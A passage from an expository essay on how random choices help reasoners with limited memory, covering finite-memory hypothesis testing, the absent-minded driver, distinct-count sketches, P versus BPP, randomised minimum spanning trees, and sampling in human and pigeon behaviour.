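The odds of being right are 99r to 1 with the first coin and 1 to 9r with the second. They are equal when r² = 1/891, or r is about 0.034, which gives odds of √11 to 1, or about 3.3 to 1, with either coin. The guesser is therefore right 77% of the time, and this figure doesn't fall as the flips continue. The machine that switches only once does better for roughly the first 58 flips, so the random bits help only when there are more flips than that.

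Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, proved that no two-state machine, random or not, can beat this in the long run. One heads favours the 99% coin by a factor of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and one tails favours the 90% coin by a factor of 10. The product of these factors, γ, is 11. When the two coins are equally likely, the best possible odds of being right with m states are γ^((m−1)/2) to 1. Three states give 11 to 1, or 92%, and five give 121 to 1, or over 99%. In general a machine can only approach these limits, by making some of its random moves rarer and rarer.

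Here the guesser's random bits affect its belief. A guesser in state "99" should give the 99% coin a probability of 77%, and one in state "90" should give it 23%. Two guessers that watched the same flips may disagree if, by chance, only one of them returned to "99". Even so, the average squared error of these probabilities is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18, compared with 0.24 for a guesser that remembers only the last flip and draws the correct conclusion from it.

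*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) points out that a machine can benefit from randomising its moves between states, but never from randomising the answer it gives in a particular state. So this benefit doesn't justify the reasoner that chooses at random between holding 0.6 and holding 0.8.

### Why the averaging argument fails

By the averaging argument, which holds here too, some fixed sequence of flips, written down in advance, would do at least as well as fresh ones. The sequence might amount to an instruction such as "if you are in state 90 and see heads on flip 31, 58 or 90, return to 99". But a machine has to keep track of which flip it is on to follow this instruction, and two states can't count to 31. A counter takes 10 bits for 1,000 flips and unlimited memory for an endless series. As Berg and colleagues explain, fixing the randomness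 produces a machine whose rules change over time, which the reasoner can't run.

The reasoner could also flip a coin once, at the start, to choose among the fixed two-state machines. The averaging argument does apply to that choice, so the reasoner would be right at most 54.5% of the time in the long run. To reach 77%, it has to keep flipping coins.

Giving the machine a clock that doesn't count as memory makes the problem too easy, because three states are then enough to distinguish two coins with as small an error as we like.

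The memory saved can be large. Suppose one coin lands tails once in a million flips and another once in a hundred, and a machine must guess which one is being flipped. A two-state machine that guesses the second coin after any tails, and returns to guessing the first with probability 1/10,000 after each heads, is right about 99% of the time. A fixed machine can match this by counting the flips since the last tails, up to 400, but it needs 401 states, or nine bits instead of one. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of states, there are problems in which every fixed machine of that size is hardly better than chance, while a random machine with two states is almost always right.

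The memory saved by using random bits matters less to a reasoner that has a lot of memory. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any one problem, a deterministic machine can beat the best random one with a fixed number of extra bits, however large the random machine's memory is. If that number is nine, the extra bits are a large addition to a one-bit machine but a trivial one to a machine with a million bits.

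The number of extra bits of memory a deterministic machine needs depends on the problem because all its rare events come from the data. If the data are coin flips, its least likely move from any state is as likely as the rarer side of the coin. To do something less often than that, it has to wait for a run of several flips and use extra states to track the run. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, used this fact to show that a deterministic machine can need arbitrarily many times more states to match a randomised one. For other tasks, random bits make little difference. As memory grows, the squared error in estimating a coin's bias falls at the same rate with or without them.

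### Drivers who forget

*Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) gives an even simpler example, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A tired driver is going home from a concert. The first exit leads to a swamp, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who takes neither ends up at a hotel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and a driver who reaches the second won't remember passing the first.

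Without random bits, the driver must do the same thing at both exits. Always turning leads to the swamp and never turning leads to the hotel, so the best fixed plan is worth 1. A single coin flip before setting off can't improve on this, since it only chooses between those two plans. But if the driver turns with probability p at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p².

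The expected payoff is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Out of every nine trips, the driver then reaches the swamp three times, home twice and the hotel four times, on average.

The averaging argument still holds once the driver is on the road. On this plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three. If we count every arrival at an exit equally, the chance that the driver is now at the first exit is 3/5. Turning is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which also averages 1.6. So at each exit the random draw only breaks a tie, as the averaging argument requires. The benefit of randomising appears when the driver compares whole plans before leaving.

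Forgetting has a similar effect on the driver who worries about hidden patrol officers. In Icard's longer version, she passes 35 stop signs, and each stop increases the wear on her car by 10%, so K stops cost 1.1^K. Driving through a sign still costs 2 on average. Stopping every time costs 28.1. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, which costs 27.1, but she has to keep count. If she can't remember what she did at earlier signs, she can drive through each one with probability 0.1, which costs 27.4 on average and achieves about two thirds of the saving from counting.

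### Counting without a list

A restaurant owner wants to know how many different people visited in a year, but has no room to keep a list. The owner can give each customer a random number between 0 and 1, calculated from the person's name so that repeat visits produce the same number and don't affect the result. The owner remembers only the smallest number so far. With d different customers, the smallest is about 1/d on average, so if it is 0.0005, the owner estimates that there were 2,000.

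A single estimate of this kind is within a factor of two of the truth less than half the time. Using 100 separate numbering rules and averaging the smallest numbers reduces the typical error to about 10%. More efficient versions need roughly 1/ε² + log₂ n bits for n visits and a relative error of ε, according to Berg and colleagues. For a billion visits and an error of 10%, that is about 130 bits, ignoring constant factors.

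No deterministic method with a small memory can match this on every sequence of visits. If the memory is small enough, some two groups of 1,000 people with few members in common will leave it in the same state. Suppose one of these groups has already visited, and the first group now comes in. The correct total is 1,000 if the earlier visitors were also the first group, and nearly 2,000 if they were the second. The memory is the same in both cases, so the estimate is too, and it must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

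Icard treats this as another failure of the averaging argument, but it differs from the case of the forgetful driver because the owner makes all the random choices before the first customer arrives. An owner with a reliable prior over sequences of visits could choose the best numbering rule in advance, without coins. The random rule has a guarantee that holds for every sequence, which is the benefit Aaronson defended in the argument with Yudkowsky.

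### Is the coin a hidden memory?

One might object that these comparisons are unfair because a source of random bits is extra memory. That is true of a source that keeps a record of earlier draws. Suppose the tired driver carries a box with two chips, one of them marked "turn", and at each exit draws a chip, obeys it and throws it away. Half the time the driver turns at the first exit and ends up in the swamp. Otherwise, the "turn" chip is still in the box at the second exit, and the driver gets home. This plan is worth 2, compared with 4/3 for independent random draws, because the box keeps a record that the driver has passed an exit.

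A pseudorandom generator also keeps a record, a stored number that changes after each use. Without it, the generator would produce the same output every time. The objection is therefore right about pseudorandom bits, and a fair comparison should count the generator's memory.

A real coin lets the driver act differently at two exits that look the same, but it can't help match the action to the exit, because each flip is independent of earlier flips and of which exit the driver has reached. One bit of memory, set when the driver passes the first exit, would help far more. The driver would then get home every time, for a value of 4.

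A reasoner with no built-in source of random bits can extract them from its data. For example, if it observes coin flips, it can take them in pairs, count heads-tails as 1 and tails-heads as 0, and ignore the other pairs. These bits are fair whatever the coin's bias, but Berg and colleagues note that storing them may take a lot of memory. Shubert (1974), in *Finite-memory classification of Bernoulli sequences using reference samples*, found a source that takes less memory. If the machine can also watch sample flips from both of the possible coins, it needs less than one extra bit of memory to match the best randomised machine. Hellman's deterministic machines don't generate pseudorandom numbers, and Hellman thought that setting memory aside for this was far from optimal.

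### Do random bits save time?

Computer scientists study whether random bits save time by comparing two classes of yes-or-no questions, P and BPP. P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without random bits. BPP contains those that a program with random bits can answer in polynomial time with at most a 1% chance of error on every input. The exact figure doesn't matter, because the program can run several times and take the majority answer. Three runs reduce a 1% error to about 0.03%.

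Every question in P is also in BPP. Researchers long hoped to find questions in BPP that are outside P, but Icard reports that most now expect the two classes to be equal. The main reason is a method for replacing coin flips with pseudorandom bits. Suppose a program uses a million flips, and a generator can stretch a 20-bit seed into a million bits that work almost as well. We can run the program on all 2^20 seeds (about a million) and take the majority answer. This uses no coin flips and multiplies the running time by about a million. The total time stays polynomial if the seed's length grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

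Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that such generators exist if there is a problem that a program can solve in exponential time but that only exponentially large circuits can solve. (A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of one length.) Roughly, anyone who could tell the generator's output from real coin flips could use that ability to build a smaller circuit for the hard problem.

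As of early December 2026, the question still appears to be open. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that deciding whether certain logical formulas are satisfiable takes exponential time. Researchers had believed it for a quarter of a century, according to Port's *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*. The refutation gives some reason for caution about similar assumptions, but Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem needs only one hard problem, and many candidates seem much harder than satisfiability. Even if P equals NP, BPP equals P, by a theorem that Michael Sipser and Péter Gács proved in 1983.

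Most researchers also expect that random bits don't change which questions a program can answer when its memory grows like the logarithm of the input's length. This is compatible with Hellman and Cover's theorems because such a program can reread its input and keep track of its position, while the two-state guesser can't count and sees each flip only once. Tracking a position in a million-bit input takes only 20 bits of memory.

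Even if P equals BPP, removing the random bits from an algorithm could make it much slower. If the number of steps rose from n to n³, a problem of size one million that took a thousandth of a second would take about 30 years on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

Much smaller losses can also matter. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) describe someone who wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. Suppose each round of a primality test costs a millionth of a dollar. For a 300-digit number, Miller's deterministic test costs about 95 cents. Twenty rounds of a random test cost 0.002 cents, and the risk of error adds at most two billionths of a dollar to the expected cost. The random test is better value, even though primality is in P.

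### A problem where the coins came first

Suppose we want to connect 1,000 towns by cable as cheaply as possible, choosing from 100,000 possible links with known prices. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a randomised method that finds it in average time proportional to the number of links.

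The method flips a coin for each link and first solves the problem for the links whose coins came up heads. This gives a cheap network F, which may not connect every town. A link is "heavy" if adding it to F would complete a loop in which it is the most expensive link, as Salavatipour and Yu (2025) explain in *Linear-Time MST and Arborescences*. The method can discard every heavy link, because the rest of the loop connects the same towns more cheaply.

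Very few links survive. We can see why by going through the links from cheapest to most expensive and flipping each link's coin only when we reach it. If the heads so far already connect the link's two towns, the link is heavy whatever its coin shows. Otherwise it survives, and if its coin lands heads it joins F. F contains no loops, so it can have at most 999 links. On average half the surviving links join F, so on average at most 1,998 of the 100,000 survive. The method then solves the much smaller problem that remains. Its answer is always correct, and the coins affect only how long it takes.

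For the next three decades, nobody could prove that a deterministic method was as fast. Bernard Chazelle came very close in 2000, with a method whose running time exceeds linear by a factor that grows extremely slowly. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time method, and wrote that an AI model had generated its main ideas. The 31-year delay fits Jaynes's maxim that the non-random method takes more thinking. Until then, anyone who needed a linear-time guarantee had good reason to use a randomised method.

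### Do people think by drawing samples?

People's judgements often vary as if they came from random draws. Besides the card experiments, Icard describes one in which participants were told that a film had earned $40 million so far and estimated its final total. Together, their answers were spread out much like the totals of real films, rather than clustered at the most probable figure.

One explanation is that people imagine a few possible cases at random, with likelier cases coming to mind more often, and then choose whatever works best in those cases. If 70% of the cards are blue, someone who imagines a single card will say "blue" 70% of the time. As people imagine more cases, their choice becomes less random and approaches the best one. Icard reports that people's choices in the experiments fit a small number of imagined cases, and that people choose less randomly when they have more time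 or more at stake.

Edward Vul and colleagues argued in *One and Done?* (2014) that stopping after very few samples can be the best policy. Their case is mainly a calculation about the cost of time, and a simple example shows how it works. Suppose someone faces many yes-or-no questions, and the probability of "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Following the majority of the samples gives these results:

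| Samples per question | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. If giving an answer takes as long as drawing ten samples, a person who draws one sample per question can answer 13 questions in the time it takes someone who draws three samples per question to answer 11. On average, the person drawing one sample gets 8.7 right and the person drawing three gets 7.7.

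This shows that drawing one sample could be sensible, but it doesn't show that people do it. Data about groups are weak evidence, because answers may vary across a group even if each person has a fixed opinion. In 2008, Michael Mozer and colleagues found that the group's accuracy in the earlier prediction experiments could arise even if each person remembered only two relevant examples. Those examples are also a small sample, but they come from past experience and may stay the same from one question to the next. Evidence that one person's answers vary is more useful. In another 2008 study, Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice, and the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

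In 2020, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues proposed a later version of the theory, in which people adjust for having few samples. Someone who imagines one day and sees rain might then give rain a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. In the example above, 2/3 is the right probability after one "yes".

A rival explanation treats randomness as the default. Neurons fire irregularly, and Icard discusses models in which a person starts with a random tendency to act and must spend effort to make it more definite. The best balance between effort and reward then leaves some randomness in place. On this view, random behaviour can be sensible even if the randomness itself is useless, because removing it would take more effort than the extra reward justifies.

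The clearest sign that animals randomise when memory runs short comes from an experiment Armando Machado published in 1993. Pigeons pecked a left or a right key, and earned more food the more evenly they used all the possible sequences of a given length. For single pecks, the best fixed pattern is to alternate, and the birds learned it. For pairs, the best is left, left, right, right, and they learned that too, with slightly more difficulty. For sequences of three, the pattern is eight pecks long, LLLRLRRR, and none of the birds learned it. Almost all of them ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin flips. Random pecking uses all the sequences about equally often and requires no memory of earlier pecks.
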